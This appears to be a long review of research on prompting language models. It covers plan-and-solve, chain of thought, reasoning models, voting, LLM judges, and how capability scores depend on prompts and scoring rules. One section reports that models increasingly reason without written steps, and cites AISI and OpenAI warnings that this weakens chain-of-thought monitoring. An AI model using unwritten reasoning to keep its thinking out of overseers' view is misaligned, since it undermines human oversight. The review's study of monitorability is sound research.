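For many models and datasets, answering immediately from a plan produced only a small part of the gain over direct prompting. Most of the gain required working through the steps. Running the plan as a program usually gave the best results. For logic problems, the plan was a set of formal statements run through an automated theorem prover, and the results were similar.

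This is consistent with the calculation errors that Zhou and colleagues found on MATH, and with the finding that most of step-back prompting's remaining physics errors came after the model had stated the right principle. It also explains why plan-and-solve and ordinary chain of thought score so similarly, since both have the model work through the steps.

Sprague and colleagues also compared the two kinds of prompt directly. They ran four common zero-shot prompts, including one from the plan-and-solve paper, on seven datasets with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The average scores differed very little, and no prompt was consistently best.

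### Tasks where written reasoning does harm

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where a chain of thought makes answers worse. They took six psychology tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and adapted them for models. On three of the six, most or all of the models also did worse with a chain of thought.

In one test, the model sees 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and must decide whether a new string follows them. Invalid strings differ from valid ones by a single letter, and guessing would get 50% right. GPT-4o got 87.5% right with direct prompting but 64.4% with a chain of thought. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method, raised GPT-4o's score only two points above its chain-of-thought result, still well below direct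 prompting.

In another task, models were shown a face and then had to pick it out of five images of people who all fit the same verbal description. All six models tested did worse with a chain of thought. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The remaining task shows most clearly how a chain of thought can do harm. The model must learn which of two labels belongs to each of ten vehicles, and it gets feedback after every guess. One visible feature predicts the label for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly. Since the earlier feedback stays in the prompt, the model only has to find the same plate and copy its label. With direct prompting, GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list on average to get every label right. With a chain of thought it needed 12.5, often reaching the limit of 15 without success. Its accuracy levelled off at eight out of ten,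 which is what it would get by relying on the visible feature alone. When the prompt firmly told the model to match licence plates, the chain of thought did as well as direct prompting.

The written reasoning influenced the answer here, as it does in arithmetic, but the model wrote a plausible rule that had exceptions. Step-back prompting, which asks for the general principle first, may well make this worse, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

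Effects were mixed on the other three tasks, where Liu and colleagues had expected a chain of thought to do less harm. When GPT-4o had to judge whether two statements contradicted each other, a chain of thought raised its accuracy on one set from 53.2% to 93.9%. Because the researchers selected all six tasks for their effect on people, the study can't show how common such harm is in ordinary use.

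### What remains of the 2023 claims

Plan-and-solve has a well-established advantage over direct answers in arithmetic, because that advantage comes from writing out steps in general. It has not been shown to consistently outperform "Let's think step by step". The original gains over that prompt may well have been real for text-davinci-003, but they did not carry over to most of the models and tasks in these tests.

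The tests give little reason to doubt SPP's original claim about stories with many trivia answers. Suzgun and Kalai did not test such a task, and Gao and colleagues did and confirmed the result with GPT-4. The tests do count against using SPP as a general reasoning method, since it helped on some tasks but halved the score on another.

The strongest result for step-back prompting concerned search, where a better query adds documents that the model would otherwise lack. A comparison between reasoning and direct answering does not measure this benefit, so the result stands. BSM's reduction of position bias also stands, though none of these studies repeated it.

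All the models in these tests are now old. Most of the evidence on plan-and-solve and SPP comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and the newest models that Sprague and colleagues used date from 2024. Later models often reason at length without being prompted to, but the effects of reasoning are still mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helps on some kinds of commonsense question and hurts on others, and *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe.

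## Prompting models that are trained to reason, late 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering even if the prompt doesn't ask for one. The prompting methods of 2023 work by getting a model to write something useful before its answer. If a model already does this because of its training, the prompts may add little.

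### How o1 and R1 learned to reason

OpenAI and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. OpenAI has published few details about o1. For R1, training on problems with checkable answers went roughly like this:

1. The model wrote several chains of thought for the same problem, each with an answer.
2. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format.
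3. Training made the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.

If one attempt in four is right, training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. The model learns nothing from a problem when all four attempts get the same score, so the most useful problems are those it solves some of the time.

The score doesn't depend on how the model reasons. Habits such as checking a result or starting again become more common because attempts that include them are more often right. (DeepSeek also showed R1 some examples of readable reasoning first.)

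In its report on R1, DeepSeek recommended describing the problem directly and leaving out worked examples, because few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance. In 2022, such examples had been the standard way to get a chain of thought.

### Eight prompts, with and without built-in reasoning

The ReasonLab study of July 2026 is the largest controlled test of whether prompts still matter. Preet and colleagues compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, ranging from elementary science to medicine, industrial sensors and graduate-level questions. They scored 480,927 answers to about 4,300 questions, from 27 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

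Twelve of those combinations received all eight prompts. Eight were models from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, run with no built-in reasoning requested. The other four were open-weight reasoning models from 2025, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3. The table gives the change in average accuracy compared with direct prompting, in percentage points:

| Technique | What the prompt adds | No reasoning requested | Reasoning enabled |
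|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical | Invent and solve three similar problems first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-solve | Gather information, make a plan, answer step by step | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Chain of thought | Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Chain of thought with a persona | Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Inductive chain of thought | Use step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
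| Generated background | Write a background document, then answer from it | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Repetition | The same prompt several times | −1.15 | −0.39 |

Direct prompting itself scored 48.3% in the first group and 70.8% in the second.

In the first group, all five prompts that ask for reasoning helped, and the differences among them were not significant. The persona prompt used a reliability engineer even for medical questions, yet it helped about as much as an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Repeating the question made the prompt longer without helping, so length alone doesn't explain the gains. Preet and colleagues conclude that the five prompts help in the same way, by making the model work something out before it answers.

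In the second group, none of the five prompts made a significant difference. The p-value for plan-and-solve implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of about 0.4, so the test was precise enough to detect a gain like the one in the first group. The models also had plenty of room to improve, since they got 29% of the questions wrong. The likely explanation is that they already did what they were being prompted to do.

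The two groups contain different models, so the second group might respond less to prompts for some reason other than built-in reasoning. A cleaner test would run all eight prompts on the same model with its reasoning switched off and then on. Reasoning could be switched off in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but Preet and colleagues used only direct prompting with those models for the main comparisons.

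Generated background was the only technique that significantly harmed the performance of reasoning models. It is also the closest of the eight techniques to step-back prompting without search, because the model writes supporting knowledge in one step and uses it in the next. A false statement in that text can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. Step-back prompting, which the study didn't test, asks for something narrower and so may be less risky.

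### Switching reasoning on, and giving it more room

Preet and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may spend before its answer. These are the accuracies of two models with direct prompting, in percent:

| Setting | Reasoning budget (tokens) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 61.20 | 68.11 |
| Low | 1,024 | 73.37 | 68.11 |
| Medium | 8,192 | 73.94 | 70.22 |

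Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions from nine of the datasets and GPT-5.4 from all ten, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Raising the reasoning setting from off to medium added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Preet and colleagues conclude that switching reasoning on matters much more than the size of the budget. GPT-5.4's results support this, since it made nearly all of its gain at the low setting. But Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing at the low setting, even though it used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question, and improved only with the larger budget.

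A larger budget would probably add little on these questions, since the tested models used only 7% to 20% of their budget on average at the medium setting.

Turning reasoning off doesn't always work. An earlier GPT-5 model still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when set not to reason, and used an average of 1,369 tokens on each. Preet and colleagues therefore left its 16.86-point gain out of the on-off comparison.

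They suggest that some models may do part of the reasoning internally when they answer directly, so written reasoning would add less. This could explain the small gain for Claude Sonnet 4, but token counts and final answers can't confirm it.

### A 30-point difference from reading the wrong answer

The analogical prompt ranked first in the group of models without built-in reasoning, but it would have ranked last if Preet and colleagues had read the replies to it slightly differently.

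All the prompts ask for the answer in a fixed format that a program can find. The analogical prompt also has the model invent three practice problems and answer them in the same format. A reply that follows the instructions therefore contains four answers, and only the last is for the real question. More than 95% of the replies contained several answers, and in 72% the first differed from the last.

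The method's accuracy is 52.96% when the program scores the last answer but 22.50% when it scores the first, which is usually the answer to an invented problem. For the other techniques, this choice changed accuracy by only 0.1 points on average.

The prompt also tells the model to vary the "failure modes" of a piece of equipment across the practice problems, which makes little sense for a medical question. Preet and colleagues used each published template without adapting it, so an adapted version might have scored higher.

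ReasonLab used one answer per question at temperature 0 and left out the strongest models of late 2026. It covered only multiple-choice questions, so its results reveal little about long pieces of writing, search or judging, where the evidence for SPP, step-back prompting and BSM was strongest. Rao and Callison-Burch used newer models, but only to compare ways of judging.

### Prompts that shorten the reasoning

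A prompt can still change how much a reasoning model writes. Struppek and colleagues, who had found no benefit from plan-and-solve on Qwen3 models, also tested a method that replaces the problem with a list of facts.

In their example, an apple costs $2, a pear costs one and a half times as much, and Eve wants to eat more healthily. The task is to find the price of two apples and two pears. The list includes the two prices and the question but not Eve's diet. The reasoning model receives only this list and an instruction to reason from it.

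With lists written by GPT-5 mini, the largest Qwen3 model tested used about 2,300 tokens per problem on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 4,400 with the original wording. Accuracy was the same, but a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right, so a small loss of reliability could go undetected. Accuracy fell slightly on the harder AIME problems, which contain few unnecessary details.

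The lists improved accuracy on one set of problems with unusually large numbers. With the original wording, the models sometimes treated a number as a typo and changed it, and they did this less with the list. Struppek and colleagues point out that an instruction to take the numbers as given might have worked just as well.

### Smaller returns from voting

Self-consistency added about 18 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K in 2022. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested a version of the idea on two Gemini 2.5 models, using an extra model call to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting how often each answer appeared.

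On HotpotQA, taking 20 samples instead of one raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, and used about 20 times as many tokens. On competition mathematics, the larger model's accuracy rose from 98.0% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens.

Loo concludes that sampling many answers is now mostly wasteful. This is reasonable for tasks a model nearly always gets right, but the mathematics result can also be read as favouring extra samples. They cut the error rate from 2.0% to 0.4%, a reduction of four-fifths, and most of that reduction came from the first two extra samples. For a user who needs to avoid mistakes, three samples might be worth the money.

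Loo also reports that the smaller model's mathematics score fell slightly with more than 15 samples, and takes this as evidence that extra samples add noise. With so few questions, the decline could be due to chance.

Harder problems leave more errors for voting to correct, but the results are mixed. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three small open-weight reasoning models on two sets of problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They compared a single attempt of 24,000 reasoning tokens with a vote among three attempts of 8,000 each. Voting scored higher in two of the six combinations of model and problem set, lower in two and the same in two.

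### Parallel attempts with a merge

Branch-solve-merge suits AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, because several copies of a model can work on parts of a task at the same time.

Iacobacci and colleagues tested a simpler version in which three model calls each produce a separate solution to the whole problem. A fourth call receives all three solutions and writes one final answer.

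Each of the four calls had 6,000 reasoning tokens, for the same total of 24,000. The table shows how many of the 30 problems in each set the models solved:

| Model and problem set | One long attempt | Vote among three | Three attempts and a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20 | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
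| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2024 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2025 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The merge did better than one long attempt in three cases and never did worse. A vote uses only the final answers, while a merging call can compare the steps behind them and may pick out a correct minority solution.

The test may have put the single attempt at a disadvantage. When a model finished early, the program inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue until it had used a minimum number of tokens, even if it had already found the right answer. This sometimes added many thousands of tokens. With a minimum of 20,000 tokens instead of 24,000, Qwen3-8B solved 22 of the problems from 2024 in one attempt, only two fewer than with the merge.

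These experiments also included a method based on Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. Using this method with 24,000 tokens in total, Qwen3-8B solved 18 of the 2024 problems and 20 of the 2025 problems, compared with 20 and 18 for one long attempt. So a separate criticism step did not consistently help a model that can already question its own work while reasoning.

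### Judges trained to plan

Researchers also began to train models to follow the kinds of steps that the 2023 prompts had specified. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes EvalPlanner, an LLM judge trained to plan an evaluation, carry out the plan and then give a verdict. Swarnadeep Saha had also led the work on BSM.

In one example, a text describes a French pub called The Phoenix, and the instruction is to extract only its name and type. Answer A also lists the location and price range, while answer B gives just the two items. The judge writes a plan to check for the requested items, then their accuracy, then anything extra. It follows the plan and chooses B.

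As in BSM, the judge writes its plan before it receives the answers. If x is the instruction, a and b are the answers, z is the plan, e is the written evaluation and y is the verdict, the probability of a verdict is

P(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e P(z | x) × P(e | z, x, a, b) × P(y | e, z, x, a, b)

The first factor contains no a or b, so the plan can't favour either answer. The sums run over every plan and evaluation the judge might write. A verdict can therefore be wrong because the plan is poor or because the judge carries out a good plan badly, and the training addresses both.

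The model wrote five plans for each instruction and eight evaluations per plan, four with the answers in one order and four in the other. Saha and colleagues had constructed the pairs of answers, so they knew which answer was better. For mathematics, they paired a correct solution with a wrong one. For other requests, the worse answer was a response to an altered version of the instruction. They then trained the model to prefer the plans and evaluations that had led to the right verdict.

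On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 84.0% for the original Llama model to 93.9%. On requests with up to five explicit constraints, it rose from 44.4% to 56.6%, counting only verdicts that were correct with the two answers in either order. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it rose only from 50.3% to 50.9%. A plan can include checking whether a proof is correct, but the judge must still be able to do the check.

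A smaller experiment compared plan formats, including lists of criteria like those BSM's branch step writes. Judges trained with lists of criteria scored 83.9%, no better than the untrained model. Those trained with lists of questions to verify scored 84.8%, and those trained with plans in any form the model chose scored 86.8%. A free-form plan can include a worked reference answer or a test for code, which a list of criteria usually leaves out.

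Planning explains only part of EvalPlanner's success, however. A judge trained to give a verdict with no written reasoning scored 86.2%, nearly as much as the 86.8% for free plans. Training on comparisons between successful and unsuccessful attempts produced the larger gain, to 90.5%.

### Teaching a model from its own attempts

In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) used prompts to produce training material meant to teach small models to check their answers and try again, without copying a stronger model.

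They started with Countdown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24. The task might be to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The method has four steps:

1. The model attempts each puzzle 64 times, 16 times with each of four prompts. One prompt is "Let's think step by step", and another asks for a detailed plan and then its execution.
2. The model reviews each attempt, and a program keeps only the reviews that judge it correctly.
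3. The program joins several attempts and reviews into one text, with phrases such as "Wait..." between them. Some of the attempts may be wrong, but the last is always right.
4. The model trains on these texts, and then by reinforcement learning on new puzzles.

Planning is thus only one source of the material. The method teaches checking and retrying, which are closer to the criticism phase in SPP than to plan-and-solve.

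The training puzzles had three numbers, and the test puzzles had four to six. Reinforcement learning alone raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 1.9% to 15.8%. Training on the joined texts first raised accuracy only to 2.8%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 25.1%, compared with 21.2% for a version first trained on R1's reasoning. The joined texts seem to have given the model habits that became useful once it could learn when to apply them.

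The benefit was smaller or absent on other tasks. After training on Countdown, the model scored 68.2% on GSM8K and 60.8% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 67.7% and 62.6% for reinforcement learning alone. Checking is most useful when an answer is easier to verify than to find, as in number puzzles. It helps less with a question about where people usually keep something, because a model that doesn't know the answer may not recognise it either.

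### Conversation without named characters

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a paper by researchers from Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute, examines whether reasoning models write discussions like those in solo performance prompting without being asked to.

They collected chains of thought for 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label them. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same origin but no such reasoning training, R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely to ask a question and then answer it, and 21.3 points more likely to change perspective. These figures account for text length, so they don't just reflect R1's longer replies.

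In one task, R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." It generated a version, then an objection that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original, then another version. The objection serves the same purpose as a critic's comment in SPP, but R1 wasn't prompted to simulate a critic and didn't attribute the objection to any speaker.

To test whether such passages help, the researchers took a smaller model trained on R1's output and found a pattern of internal activity that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the pattern in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

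This is good evidence that the pattern affects reasoning, but the effect may not come from the model simulating different people. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work much more often, and an expression of surprise may simply make it look again at what it has just written. Randomly chosen conversational patterns did only about four points better than patterns unrelated to conversation, so most of the large gain was specific to this pattern.

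In another experiment, models were rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, and their reasoning came to include more self-questioning and changes of perspective. Models first trained on example dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on. These results support SPP's use of dialogue more than its use of named experts, which fits the weak effect of personas on accuracy.

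### Reasoning that stays off the page

All of these methods rely on written text. In 2022, one model needed written steps to subtract 20 apples from 23 and add 6, but by late 2026 models could solve much harder problems without writing any steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

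OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(y_t | y_<t))

A model that gives each actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence from several sources, also reports a strong correlation.

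OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. A looped transformer uses the same layers several times for each token, so it can do more steps in sequence before producing any text. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, according to draganover.

This change has a drawback, because developers use the written chain of thought to monitor what a model is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) and its accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warn that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

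Written reasoning can still improve answers. AISI's test measured only how well a model performs without it, so the test doesn't show how much it would help. But a model that can do more reasoning internally has less need for a prompt telling it to write out a plan, and the plan it writes may leave out more of the reasoning behind its answer.

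## Why a capability score depends on how it was elicited

A capability score depends on both the model and how it is used, so the same model can get very different scores on the same questions when people prompt it differently. In the step-back experiments, GPT-4's accuracy on 151 physics questions ranged from 69.4% to 84.5%, although its parameters never changed.

### Writing a score as a function

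To make this explicit, write the score as a function of four things:

S(m, p, b, r)

- m is the model.
- p is the prompting method, including the wording, any examples or tools, and the way a program combines several calls.
- b is the budget, such as a maximum number of calls or tokens.
- r is the scoring rule, which determines which replies count as correct.

A model's capability at budget b is then the highest score that any available method can reach within that budget:

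C(m, b) = max over p of S(m, p, b, r)

Nobody can try every method, so evaluators never observe C. They observe S for the methods they tried, and none of those can exceed C. The elicitation gap of a reported score is the difference between the two:

gap = C(m, b) − S(m, p, b, r)

GPT-4's physics score with direct prompting is at least about 15 points below the best it could achieve, since step-back prompting reaches 84.5% and an untried prompt might do better. If the budget allows only one reasoning call, step-back prompting is ruled out. The best known score is then 82.9%, with "Let's think step by step", and the gap is at least 13.5 points.

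The definition has to limit which prompts count, because a prompt can contain the answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt in use, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. For translating single words from French, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The final PS+ wording for Coin Flip is close to the dictionary prompt because it spells out how to solve the task.

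Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may exist but not have been found. A high score is better evidence, but it is only a rough lower bound on capability, because lucky guesses, memorised answers or a scoring rule that accepts wrong answers can push it above what the model can reliably do.

### How a prompt can reverse a ranking

The physics results from Zheng and colleagues also show what happens when two models get different prompts. The last column gives GPT-4's lead when both models get the same one:

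| Method | PaLM-2L (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 66.4 | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| Direct, one example | 64.0 | 78.4 | 14.4 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 65.0 | 82.9 | 17.9 |
| Chain of thought, one example | 61.5 | 79.3 | 17.8 |
| "Take a deep breath" | 65.7 | 74.4 | 8.7 |
| Step-back | 73.2 | 84.5 | 11.3 |

PaLM-2L with step-back prompting beats GPT-4 with direct prompting by 3.8 points, but GPT-4 leads by 11.3 points when both use step-back prompting. Someone who saw only the first comparison would wrongly conclude that PaLM-2L is the stronger model.

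In these results, the same model scores higher whenever both models get the same prompt, but its lead ranges from 3 to 18 points depending on the prompt. "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4's score a great deal and slightly lowered PaLM-2L's. A comparison that uses this prompt therefore measures both how much physics each model can do and how it responds to the prompt.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

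Trying many prompts and reporting the highest score causes the opposite error. Any score on a limited number of questions is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy is S, the standard error of its score on n questions is

standard error = √(S(1 − S) / n)

With a true accuracy of 83% and 151 questions, that is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 151), or about 3.1 points.

Suppose five prompts are equally good, so that each has a true accuracy of 83%, and their errors are independent. Some will score above 83% and some below, and the highest of five will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average. That is 1.16 × 3.1, or 3.6 points. The best prompt would appear to reach almost 87%, although it is no better than the others. The effect grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions:

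| Equally good prompts tried | Expected excess with 151 questions (points) | With 1,319 questions, as in GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 2.6 |

These figures are upper estimates because the prompts are tested on the same questions, so a set that happens to be easy raises all the scores together. If the correlation between the prompts' errors is ρ, the excess from picking the best prompt is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For five prompts and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 3.6 points to 2.5.

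GPT-4's six physics scores span 15 points, a range that chance alone can't explain. Six equally good prompts with independent errors would typically span about 8 points on 151 questions. But chance could easily produce the 1.6-point gap between step-back prompting and "Let's think step by step". Zheng and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.5 to 4.0 points for the physics scores, but these come from running the same questions five times, so they don't measure how the scores would change with a different 151 questions.

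Choosing the prompt on a separate set of questions removes the upward bias that comes from choosing it on the test questions, but the score may still understate the model's capability because a better prompt may exist.

### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning can still change a score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instructions, examples and questions fixed and changed only the formatting. For instance, a prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:" or "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER", and separate them with a line break or two vertical bars.

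They tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median difference was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Differences persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction training.

Part of the median spread could be noise. With 1,000 questions per task, the scores of ten equally good formats with independent errors would spread over 4 to 5 points by chance. Noise of that size can't explain the largest spreads, or the fifth of tasks on which every LLaMA-2 setting had a spread of at least 15 points.

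Formatting also sometimes changed which model scored higher. Sclar and colleagues compared two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least 2 points in one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. Even if an evaluator picks one format at random and uses it for every model, that format may happen to favor one of them.

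Later research shows that rewording a prompt can also change scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented. It cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking, and another in which LLaMA-2-70B-chat's scores on its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) concludes from such studies that the prompt is part of the test.

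### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this variation comes from the scoring rule, r in the formula, rather than from the models. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to take the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without reading a written reply. A model that would have written the right answer in another form then gets no credit. Sclar and colleagues used this kind of scoring for their main results.

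Hua and colleagues ran seven models with twelve prompt templates and scored the replies using both rule-based scoring and an LLM judge that compared each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rule-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

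They also measured whether the models stayed in the same order from one template to the next. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relation. The last column of the table gives the share of 50 questions that one model got right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. People marked these answers.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rule-based scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same result with all 12 templates (%) |
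|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |

The judge made the ranking more stable wherever the rule was crude. On MATH, where the rule used algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, the rule and the judge did equally well, so a careful rule can be as good as a judge. For ReasonLab's analogical prompt, too, r mattered more than p, because the score depended on which answer in the reply the program read.

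Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, but their figures support a weaker claim. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the models still changed a good deal across prompts when the judge scored the answers, and rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was right on nearly half of the questions. On MATH, the ranking was stable although the result changed on a third of the questions, presumably because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The templates also differed only in wording and layout, so these results don't show what happens when a prompt gets a model to reason, which changes the content of the reply.

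### A leaderboard rerun with other prompts

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University. A commonly reported HELM configuration uses one fixed prompt with no examples and no request to reason. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) reran seven HELM benchmarks on six models with four other prompting methods. One repeated HELM's instruction in a different template, and another added a request to reason step by step. The other two used software to search for good examples, and one of these also searched for good instructions.

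The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks in percent. The "best" column takes the highest of each model's five averages.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Zero-shot chain of thought | Best | Gain, best over HELM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 4.9 |
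| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

The ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, where a model must calculate a medical value from a patient's notes, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%, so the 13-point lead became a tie, given margins of error of about 3 points.

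Aali and colleagues picked the best prompt by its score on the test questions, which inflates that score, although the search software itself used separate questions. The inflation must be small, because using zero-shot chain of thought for every model gives an average gain of 5.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the best prompt. The changes in ranking that the paper highlights on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and MedCalc-Bench also appear with this single prompt.

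The pattern of gains explains the reversals. HELM gave every model the same prompt, which didn't ask for reasoning. o3 Mini was the only reasoning model in the group, so this lowered its score just slightly. The other models had less opportunity to reason, so their scores fell more.

Once the prompt included an instruction to reason, more elaborate methods added almost nothing to scores on average. They made each prompt about 1,800 tokens longer than HELM's, while chain of thought added 164. The experiments limited replies to fewer than 200 tokens, so a higher limit might have raised the chain-of-thought scores further.

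### Prompts measured in training compute

An understated leaderboard score may lead someone to buy the wrong model. An understated score in a safety evaluation, such as a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack, may lead a developer to release a dangerous one. The developers and governments that run these evaluations therefore need to know how much better a model could become after release without further expensive training.

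Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement:

1. Train a model with an amount of computation C and measure its performance without the technique.
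2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that would be needed to train a model that performs this well without the technique.
4. The gain is C′ / C.

(C here is computation, not capability.)

The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting comes from PaLM. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much compute (540 / 62). On joining the last letters of words, the prompting improved the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, more than scaling it up to 540 billion would have, a gain equivalent to over 67 times as much compute.

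| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per use, compared with a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | About 2 to over 26, depending on the benchmark | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on GSM8K, less on other maths benchmarks | Up to 10 times |
| An agent that searches, tests and revises its code | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
| A trained verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times |

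Davidson and colleagues mention plan-and-solve as an improvement on chain of thought but give no separate estimate for it.

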